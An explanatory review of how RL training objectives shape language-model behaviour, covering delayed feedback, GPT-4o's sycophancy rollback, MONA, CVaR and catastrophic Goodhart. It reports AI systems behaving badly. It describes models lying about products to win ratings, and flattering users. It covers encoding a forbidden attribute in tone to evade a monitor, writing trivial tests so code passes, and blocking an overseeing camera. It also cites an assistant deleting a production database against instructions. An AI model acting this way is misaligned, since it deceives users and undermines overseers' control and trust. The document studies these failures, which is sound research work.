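People sometimes change their minds about an answer after using it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation right after it, and again when they seem to have acted on it, for example when a booking confirmation arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 conversations. Their ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and trust mostly went down. With so few people and a p-value of 0.045 for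 the change in trust, this is only weak evidence that immediate ratings are too high.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the difference a precise form. Suppose a conversation ends at time $k$ and the user then acts in the world for $N$ steps. The user's utility is

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is now the state of the world, $a_t$ is the user's own action, and $r$ reflects what the user wants. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let $\bar U(s,z)$ be the expected utility if the world is really in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. Then

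$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[\bar U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[\bar U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is the user's belief about the world after the conversation, and $P$ is a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. The state of mind $z$ appears in both formulas because it determines what the user does next. In the foresight value, it also determines how well the user expects things to go.

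A chatbot can therefore raise its foresight value by helping the user act better or by making the user more optimistic. The rater's score for a reply $y$ can be written as $V(y)+e(y)$, where $V(y)$ is the true expected utility and $e(y)$ is the unjustified optimism the reply creates. Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so unjustified optimism can make the ranking wrong only when some replies create more of it than others.

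A customer might need a television with 8K resolution in a shop that has none. Liang and colleagues score buying something unsuitable as −1 and buying nothing as 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so at most 1.

| Chatbot's reply | Customer's action | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the televisions has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
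| Falsely, that option A is the cheapest with 8K | Buys A | +1 | −1 |

A rater who believes the chatbot prefers the false reply, and one who knows the outcome prefers the true one.

### Advice trained on immediate ratings

To test whether training would produce such replies, Liang and colleagues simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. A user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, made a choice and then picked the better of two conversations. In one condition it did this immediately, and in the other it first learned a simulated outcome, such as whether the item it had bought met its requirement.

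With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shopping task, utility ended below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. The trained model falsely described televisions as having 8K resolution. When feedback was given after simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shopping models on 200 people across ten scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a model trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) and ten used one trained on simulated outcomes (RLHS). Each person chose whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item, which counted as regret.

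| Average result | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second model. For the RLHF model, the immediate rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

This is good evidence that immediate feedback caused the harm, and its grade is "trained language model in an experiment". The theory predicts false optimism, the trained models produced it, and it shrank when the feedback changed. However, another language model supplied the preferences used in training, and people were involved only in testing the results. Lying was also unusually profitable in the shop because customers couldn't look anything up elsewhere. Outside the shop, immediate feedback did less damage.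 On a hallucination benchmark where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on feedback given once simulated outcomes were known.

### A short episode or a reward error?

Liang and colleagues changed the timing of the rating, so the fault looks like an episode that ended too soon. On this view, the reward for the purchase came after the episode ended, much as a token limit can cut off an answer before it earns any reward. The rater's forecast then serves as a bootstrapped value estimate, except that the policy can raise the estimate through what it tells the rater.

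But one could equally say that the rater gave a bad reply a high score, which is a reward error. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the rater more information without any delay. In the simulated shop, the claim about 8K was already false when the customer read it, so a rater with the list of features could have marked it down without simulating a purchase. The result therefore seems to be mainly a reward error, and waiting was one way to give the rater the missing facts.

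That will not be true of all advice. Whether a study plan works depends on what happens over the following months, and no list of features would settle it. In such cases, the feedback has to come later, or someone has to forecast the result without relying on the chatbot's account of it.

### Rewards for whole conversations

If the short episode were the main problem, training on longer conversations with the same reward model should help. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a 35-billion-parameter model acting as a clinical counsellor. Their reward model predicted which replies psychologists would prefer. When they trained on single replies, the reward model's score kept rising, but the counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then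 fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

They then let the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient and used the mean of the four scores as the reward. The reward model now had access to the counsellor's earlier replies, so it could penalise repetition. The MindEval score still rose at first and then declined while the reward model's score climbed. Some of the same habits returned, such as asking several questions at once. A different remedy worked in both settings. A second language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour and wrote penalties for them during training. With these penalties, the counsellor trained on single replies finished at 3.80.

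So a longer episode did not fix a faulty reward model. But the experiment doesn't test delayed feedback, because each of the four scores was still a judgement of a reply at the moment the counsellor gave it.

Another approach is to score a reply by simulating what follows. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) does this for emotional support and finds that looking two turns ahead works best. A shorter look-ahead can miss delayed effects on the user, and a longer one adds noise from the turns in between. The same trade-off makes a discount useful on simulated robots. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* gives the model a question in pieces over several turns. Sometimes a piece never arrives, and the model should then decline to answer. Because the episode covers every turn, the model can learn how an early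 guess hurts its results later.

The gains from adding conversations to preference data can be modest. *TurnWise* (2026) reports adding 10,000 multi-turn conversations to the single-turn data used to tune a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's win rate rose from 37.4% to 39.1% in multi-turn conversations and from 42.8% to 43.8% in single-turn ones. Comparing two long conversations also takes much more time and effort than comparing two replies, according to *MUSIC* (2025), which instead generates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. A reward model trained on such pairs agreed more closely with Gemini 1.5 Pro about which conversation was better. Gemini was judging only the text, however, so this agreement is little evidence of what happened to a user afterwards.

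### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users too readily. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

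OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, has more detail and is more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of a user also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

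None of the tests that could have blocked the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI went ahead because, in a trial, a small group of users had seemed to like the new version. Two days after the release the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It then fully rolled back the update, which took about a day.

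*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the trial had preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. After the rollback, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

None of this isolates the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and neither of its accounts describes a training run that left out only the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. These included the March version the company had just restored. That version came before the new reward signal, so the signal probably isn't the whole explanation.

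It is also unclear how much the short horizon mattered. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, and a person who enjoys flattery today may enjoy it next month too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that no delay is needed for a bias in the ratings to grow during training. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

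$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose replies endorsing a user's false belief all score Δ higher than replies correcting it. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With Δ = 1, a model that starts by endorsing the belief 20% of the time ends at 40% if β = 1, and at 93% if β = 0.25. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, endorsement stays rare after training unless Δ/β is large.

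In their experiments, such gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. Shapira and colleagues add that most earlier evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. The company's explanation for the GPT-4o episode, "short-term feedback", therefore remains untested.

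OpenAI's later *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but people can return without benefiting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people in mental-health crises who came back every day for many hours.

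### Short horizons as a safeguard

So far a longer view has looked like an improvement, or at worst no help. It can also be dangerous when the reward is faulty, because an agent that plans over many steps has more ways to exploit the fault. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore propose keeping the training horizon short on purpose. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises only

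$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards do not flow back to earlier actions, as if γ were 0. An action that sets up a trick several steps later gains nothing from the trick, and is worth taking only if the overseer approves of it in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them but failed a better, held-out set. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

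In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and under ordinary training the model learned to convey it through tone instead. In one example, the model described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers switched the stated nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

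The third is a small grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera is meant to end the episode after one box, but the agent can block its view with a box and then deliver both. Without discounting, blocking the camera increases the total reward whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block it, and the one-step agent with a good overseer did not.

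Part of what the ordinary agents earned came from cheating, so lower measured reward is not in itself a loss. Any real loss depends on the overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's estimates in the grid, the one-step agent became less reliable at the task, and very poor estimates required a longer horizon. MONA also gives an agent no incentive to learn a good plan that its overseer fails to recognise. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

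Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with the remedy in *RLHS*. In one version of the loan task, they determined approval for a summary by letting a frozen model finish the episode and scoring its decision. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that nationality indirectly influenced the frozen model's decision. Feedback based on simulated outcomes had brought the cheating back. But they accept that MONA can't stop a chatbot from pleasing a rater within a single reply, which is the problem Liang and colleagues set out to fix. The better choice depends on whether the policy can more easily manipulate the rater's expectations or the measured outcome. If it can manipulate both, neither method is enough.

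### Incentives that return through an outer loop

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their later results by changing the situations they will face. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call the incentive to make such changes hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

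They devised two simple "unit tests" to find out when a hidden incentive takes effect. One is a prediction task with two random targets with mean 0, where the best immediate prediction is always 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one target makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. If both variances are 1, predicting 0 for both targets gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first target at every step adds about 0.25 to the error and removes 1, for a total of about 1.25.

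The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should defect every time and average −0.5 per step, although constant cooperation would average 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it represents any attempt by a learner to influence its own future inputs.

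Without an outer loop, the basic learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. The rewards and the inner training stayed the same, but learners now often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The outer loop selected learners whose earlier actions had put them in a favourable state.

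Failures occurred even when the replacement came after every step, so the longer horizon of the outer loop can't be the only cause. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to be in the row of the table with higher rewards. A selection process can favor cooperation because of this correlation, even though the current cooperation didn't cause the higher reward. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in the same way with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

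Their remedy was to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment in the future benefited another. This brought failures close to the original level in most settings of both tests. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The evidence grade for all these results is "small test environment".

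Choosing which version of a chatbot to release is an outer loop too. Each candidate for the April 2025 update had learned from scores on its replies, but the trial also showed which candidate brought users back the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 a memo at OpenAI set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Over many releases, such selection could favour habits that keep people coming back, even if training never rewards them. This is a conjecture, and the selection is far weaker than in the unit tests, since a company picks from a handful of candidates a few times a year. To test it, researchers would need to compare the candidates a company rejected with those it released.

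## Maximising the average when the worst outcomes matter

Taking an expectation weights each possible outcome by its probability, so a slightly better result most of the time can outweigh a small chance of disaster. This is a separate issue from discounts, time limits and early ratings, which affect when reward counts.

Suppose a policy called Steady always earns a reward of 1.0, and one called Risky earns 1.2 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01. Risky's mean reward is 0.99 × 1.2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.088, so training to maximise the mean would select Risky. A deployer who cannot accept a result of −10 would choose Steady.

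An average over tasks can also hide how consistently an agent succeeds at each one. Suppose an agent called Even succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while one called Patchy always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have the same mean success rate, but a firm that repeats the same tasks every day needs every attempt to succeed. This is measured by pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Even's average pass^8 is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and Patchy's is 0.90. The firm can also learn which tasks Patchy can't do and give them to somebody else.

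### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean result over the worst given share of outcomes, α. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid R\le q_\alpha\right]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the α-quantile, the reward that a share α of outcomes do not exceed. If many outcomes tie at the quantile, this formula averages over too many of them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a form that also works with ties:

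$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

Risky's CVaR is −10 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.05, a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes are disasters and the rest earn 1.2, so the CVaR is −1.04. For any α of at least 0.01, Risky's CVaR equals 1.2 − 0.112/α. Steady therefore ranks higher until α reaches 0.56, so a deployer who averages over the worse half of outcomes would still choose it.

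To train on CVaR, an algorithm samples $B$ episodes from the current policy and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q_\alpha}\left(R_i-\hat q_\alpha\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where $\hat q_\alpha$ is the quantile within the batch and $\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the summed log-probability of the actions in episode $i$. Episodes above the quantile drop out. The factor $R_i-\hat q_\alpha$ is never positive, so the update only makes bad episodes less likely and never directly reinforces a good one.

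This means that optimising CVaR takes many samples. At α = 0.05, the algorithm discards about 95% of its samples, and 53% of 64-episode batches from Risky contain no disaster. The signal can also vanish when rewards are 0 or 1. If the model fails a task half the time, the worst 5% of attempts all score 0, so every factor in the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with the whole batch and gradually narrow it to the lowest-scoring episodes.

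### When an expectation is the right rule

The main defence of maximising the expectation is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem applies to a person whose preferences among gambles are complete and transitive, and do not jump when probabilities change slightly. The preferences must also be independent, meaning that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which one the person prefers. Then there is a function $u$, called a utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher $\mathbb{E}[u]$. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary.

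On this view, a deployer who prefers Steady has set the disaster's score too high. If the disaster scores −20 instead of −10, Risky's mean falls to 0.988, below Steady's. Any score below −18.8 has the same effect. The mistake would then lie in the reward, not in maximising its expectation.

The defence needs the deployer's preferences to satisfy the conditions, and a deployer who judges by CVaR breaks independence. Take α = 0.5 and compare a certain payment of 1 with a 75% chance of 3. Then suppose that either deal has a 30% chance of falling through and paying nothing:

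| | CVaR of the certain 1 | CVaR of the 75% chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal certain to go ahead | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 30% chance that the deal falls through | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The preference reverses, so no utility function can reproduce it. One can take this as an argument against CVaR, but a deployer whose regulator judges a system by its worst 1% of cases has to meet that standard whether or not it satisfies the axioms of expected utility.

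The defence also requires the reward to be the deployer's utility, and there is little reason to expect this when the reward is fitted to pairwise choices. Labellers compare two outputs and never choose between gambles. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores measures how consistently people choose one output over the other. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer a correct medical answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, and 99% also prefer it to an answer that recommends a lethal dose. The misspelled answer and the lethal one then both score ln 99 ≈ 4.6 below the correct one. If the correct answer scores 0, a policy that always makes the spelling mistake averages −4.6, while a policy that is correct half the time and lethal the other half averages −2.3. Training to maximise the average score therefore favours the second policy.

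The fitted scores would measure utility if people's judgements had the same amount of random error for every pair. A larger difference in utility would then produce more agreement. In practice, people can agree almost perfectly about a trivial difference that is easy to see.

Rewards of 0 and 1 capture what the deployer values only if the deployer distinguishes just success and failure. In that case, any sensible criterion improves, or at least does not get worse, as the chance of success rises, so on a single task the expectation and CVaR never rank two policies in opposite orders. Usually, though, some failures are worse than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises success rates for treating a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. It cites Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite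 instructions forbidding it. An agent that fails 9% of the time, including one run in a hundred where it wipes a database, has an average reward of 0.91, which is higher than the 0.90 of an agent that fails 10% of the time but always harmlessly.

Clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, has a similar effect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Clipping rewards to between −2 and 2 raises Risky's mean from 1.088 to 1.168.

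The theorem shows that if the deployer's preferences meet its conditions, maximising the expected value of some reward will match those preferences. Developers seldom measure such a reward, though they could by asking people to choose between gambles, for example between a guaranteed spelling mistake and a 1% chance of a lethal dose.

### Training on the worst outputs

Chaudhary and colleagues tested CVaR by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. They then looked at the most negative or toxic prompts among 5,000 test prompts. Higher scores are better:

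| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The two toxicity results are more convincing because repeated training runs differed by less than 0.1. On the film reviews, the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51 over three runs, so the gap of 0.72 is uncertain. The score on negative film reviews rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

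The risk-averse model also had a higher average reward over all prompts. This is odd if the models differ only in their objective, because no policy can have a higher average than one that maximises it. Either ordinary training had stopped short of its optimum, or the risk-averse model had moved further from its starting point. There is some evidence of the latter, as perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns text a lower probability, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive reviews. So the experiment shows a useful training method but doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Its worst cases also come from difficult prompts, unlike Risky's disaster, which is bad luck on an ordinary prompt.

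Liu and colleagues come closer to a clean test. They define CVaR separately for each prompt, over the different answers the model might give. They trained copies of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with the risk-averse method of Chaudhary and colleagues, changing only α. Training at α = 0.9 is close to ordinary training. The table compares it with α = 0.1, with each model scored on its worst 20% and worst 80% of answers:

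| Task | Worst 20%: α = 0.1 | Worst 20%: α = 0.9 | Worst 80%: α = 0.1 | Worst 80%: α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Low toxicity | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

On film reviews, the ranking reversed as the theory predicts. The cautious model did better on the worst fifth but scored 0.10 lower on the broader average. Runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the lower average could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, the cautious model did better on both measures. The 2.9-point gap in harmlessness is far larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2.

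The evidence grade for these results is "trained language model in an experiment". Training on nearly all answers neglected the worst ones, and lowering α alone reduced that neglect. But automatic classifiers supplied both the rewards and the scores in the table. The α = 0.9 models also lost on two of the three tasks when judged on the worst 80% of answers, close to what they had trained on, so part of the benefit of a small α must come from easier optimisation.

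A failure that occurs once in a million answers would occur about a thousand times in a billion. Ordinary training may barely reduce such rare failures, even when the expectation is the right objective, because an algorithm learns directly only from outputs it samples. As the model improves, bad outputs appear less often in the training data, so training does less to reduce them further. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*.

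Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad outputs that the main model might still produce. It aims to sample from

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-b\,r(x,y)}$$

With $b=1$, an output scoring −7 gets about 160,000 times the extra weight of one scoring 5. The main model then trains on the usual reward plus a term that lowers the probability of the outputs found this way.

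In a two-word completion task, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward. In models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of very bad outputs, even though the main model received half as many updates. With a weaker KL penalty, when training was further from convergence, ordinary methods with twice the updates did better than RePULSe.

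The two-word task mainly shows an optimiser failing to reach the maximum, since removing the swear words would also have raised the expected reward slightly. In the larger experiments, the KL penalty also keeps the model near its starting point, so even the optimal model produces some bad outputs. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the penalty was 2 per unit of KL divergence. At the optimum, the odds of an output scoring −7 relative to one scoring 5 are $e^{-12/2}$, or about 1/400, times their starting value. Reducing these odds further would lower the average reward minus the KL penalty.

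### When one reward makes up for another

Developers often score an answer on several criteria and add the results. Excellent style can then make up for poor safety, which Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call "constraint neglect" in *RVPO*. Adding the scores is still a form of averaging, but over criteria instead of possible outcomes.

Their baseline, GDPO, is a variant of GRPO that first rescales each reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within the group of answers, then averages the rescaled rewards $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$. RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum:

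$$A=-\frac1k\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

The soft minimum combines an answer's scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ on $n$ criteria into $-\frac{1}{k}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k s_i}\right)$, where $k > 0$. For small $k$ this is approximately the mean minus $k/2$ times the variance across criteria, and for large $k$ it approaches the lowest score. Suppose one answer scores 1 on both of two criteria and another scores 3 and −1. Both average 1, but with $k=1$ the soft minimum is 1 for the first answer and about −0.33 for the second.

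Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. They ran each method five times. The table gives the score at the best checkpoint and, after the arrow, at the end of training. "One overall score" is a version of GRPO in which a judge model rates the whole answer.

| Model size | Average of criteria (GDPO) | One overall score (GRPO) | Soft minimum (RVPO) |
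|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178 → 0.111 | 0.167 → 0.072 | 0.180 → 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192 → 0.022 | 0.196 → 0.160 | 0.214 → 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 → 0.042 | 0.242 → 0.143 | 0.254 → 0.217 |

The soft minimum's main advantage over GDPO is that it prevents the late collapse. Its advantage over a single overall score is less certain. At 14 billion parameters, the best checkpoints differ by 0.012, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.017. Montero and colleagues also considered the final score when choosing $k$ on the 7-billion-parameter medical runs, although they then used the same value at the other sizes.

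HealthBench also adds up points from many criteria, so these gains show that emphasising the weakest criterion led to a higher total, not that the deployer needed a worst-case rule. In a single set of runs at 7 billion parameters, RVPO improved accuracy, completeness and awareness of context, but somewhat reduced communication quality and instruction following. On tool use, with only two rewards, the model learned the required format faster with RVPO than with GDPO, but final accuracy was about the same.

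A minimum can also give too much weight to a bad measurement. When Montero and colleagues made one criterion's labels pure noise, a hard minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times its equal share of the weight, while the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

An expectation also gives full weight to rare high rewards, which is dangerous when a high reward may be an error. Let the measured reward be $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. RLHF normally relies on the KL penalty to keep $X$ small.

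Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet no more true value than that model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

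The proof constructs such a policy. It behaves like the starting model except that, with probability $c/t$, it produces an output whose reward exceeds a large threshold $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the expected reward. If outputs above $t$ originally had probability $\bar F(t)$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

The result depends on how fast $\bar F(t)$ falls. With $c=10$, the divergences are:

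| Threshold $t$ | Share of extreme outputs | KL if $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL if $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains the same 10 points of average reward with an ever smaller penalty by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. Nearly all of its outputs are no better than before, so the higher reward doesn't benefit a deployer. With the light tail, the penalty does not shrink toward zero.

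The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under an ordinary KL penalty. They also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value.

To find out which case applies, they tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia rewards and Starling's rewards for the Llama text looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier.

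In a direct search for sequences that Starling scored highly, the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out worse exploits.

A reward model can be unsafe even when its error is light-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed over-optimisation despite light tails, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error was not independent of the true value. Exploiting a reward model may itself make an output worse.

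Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) produced the heavy-tailed case on purpose in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a transformed reward

$$\tilde r=\operatorname{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa\in\{1,6,8,10\}$$

which keeps every pair of outputs in the same order. It nevertheless changes the ranking of policies. At κ = 8, rewards of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256, so a policy that earns 2 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0 now beats one that always earns 1. A stronger reward model, which played no part in training, judged the results. With κ above 1 and a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept climbing, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

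Zhang and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalises making a few outputs much more likely than before. The stronger model's score then typically rose and levelled off. This gives the mechanism some support in a trained language model, but they had to distort the reward drastically to produce the effect. For an undistorted reward model, catastrophic Goodhart is still supported only by a theorem. It also requires two faults at once. The reward must contain errors that training can exploit, and the objective must be an expectation, because a rare extreme score would otherwise count for less.

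### Mean success and repeated success

The difference between Even and Patchy matters for agents, which people increasingly leave to work alone. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent using GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. In ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

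Their results for three attempts also allow a comparison with Even. The last column gives the pass^3 of an agent with the same mean success on every task:

| Model | Mean success | Success in all three attempts | Same mean, every task equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

Real agents are thus much more like Patchy than like Even, though none is fully consistent.

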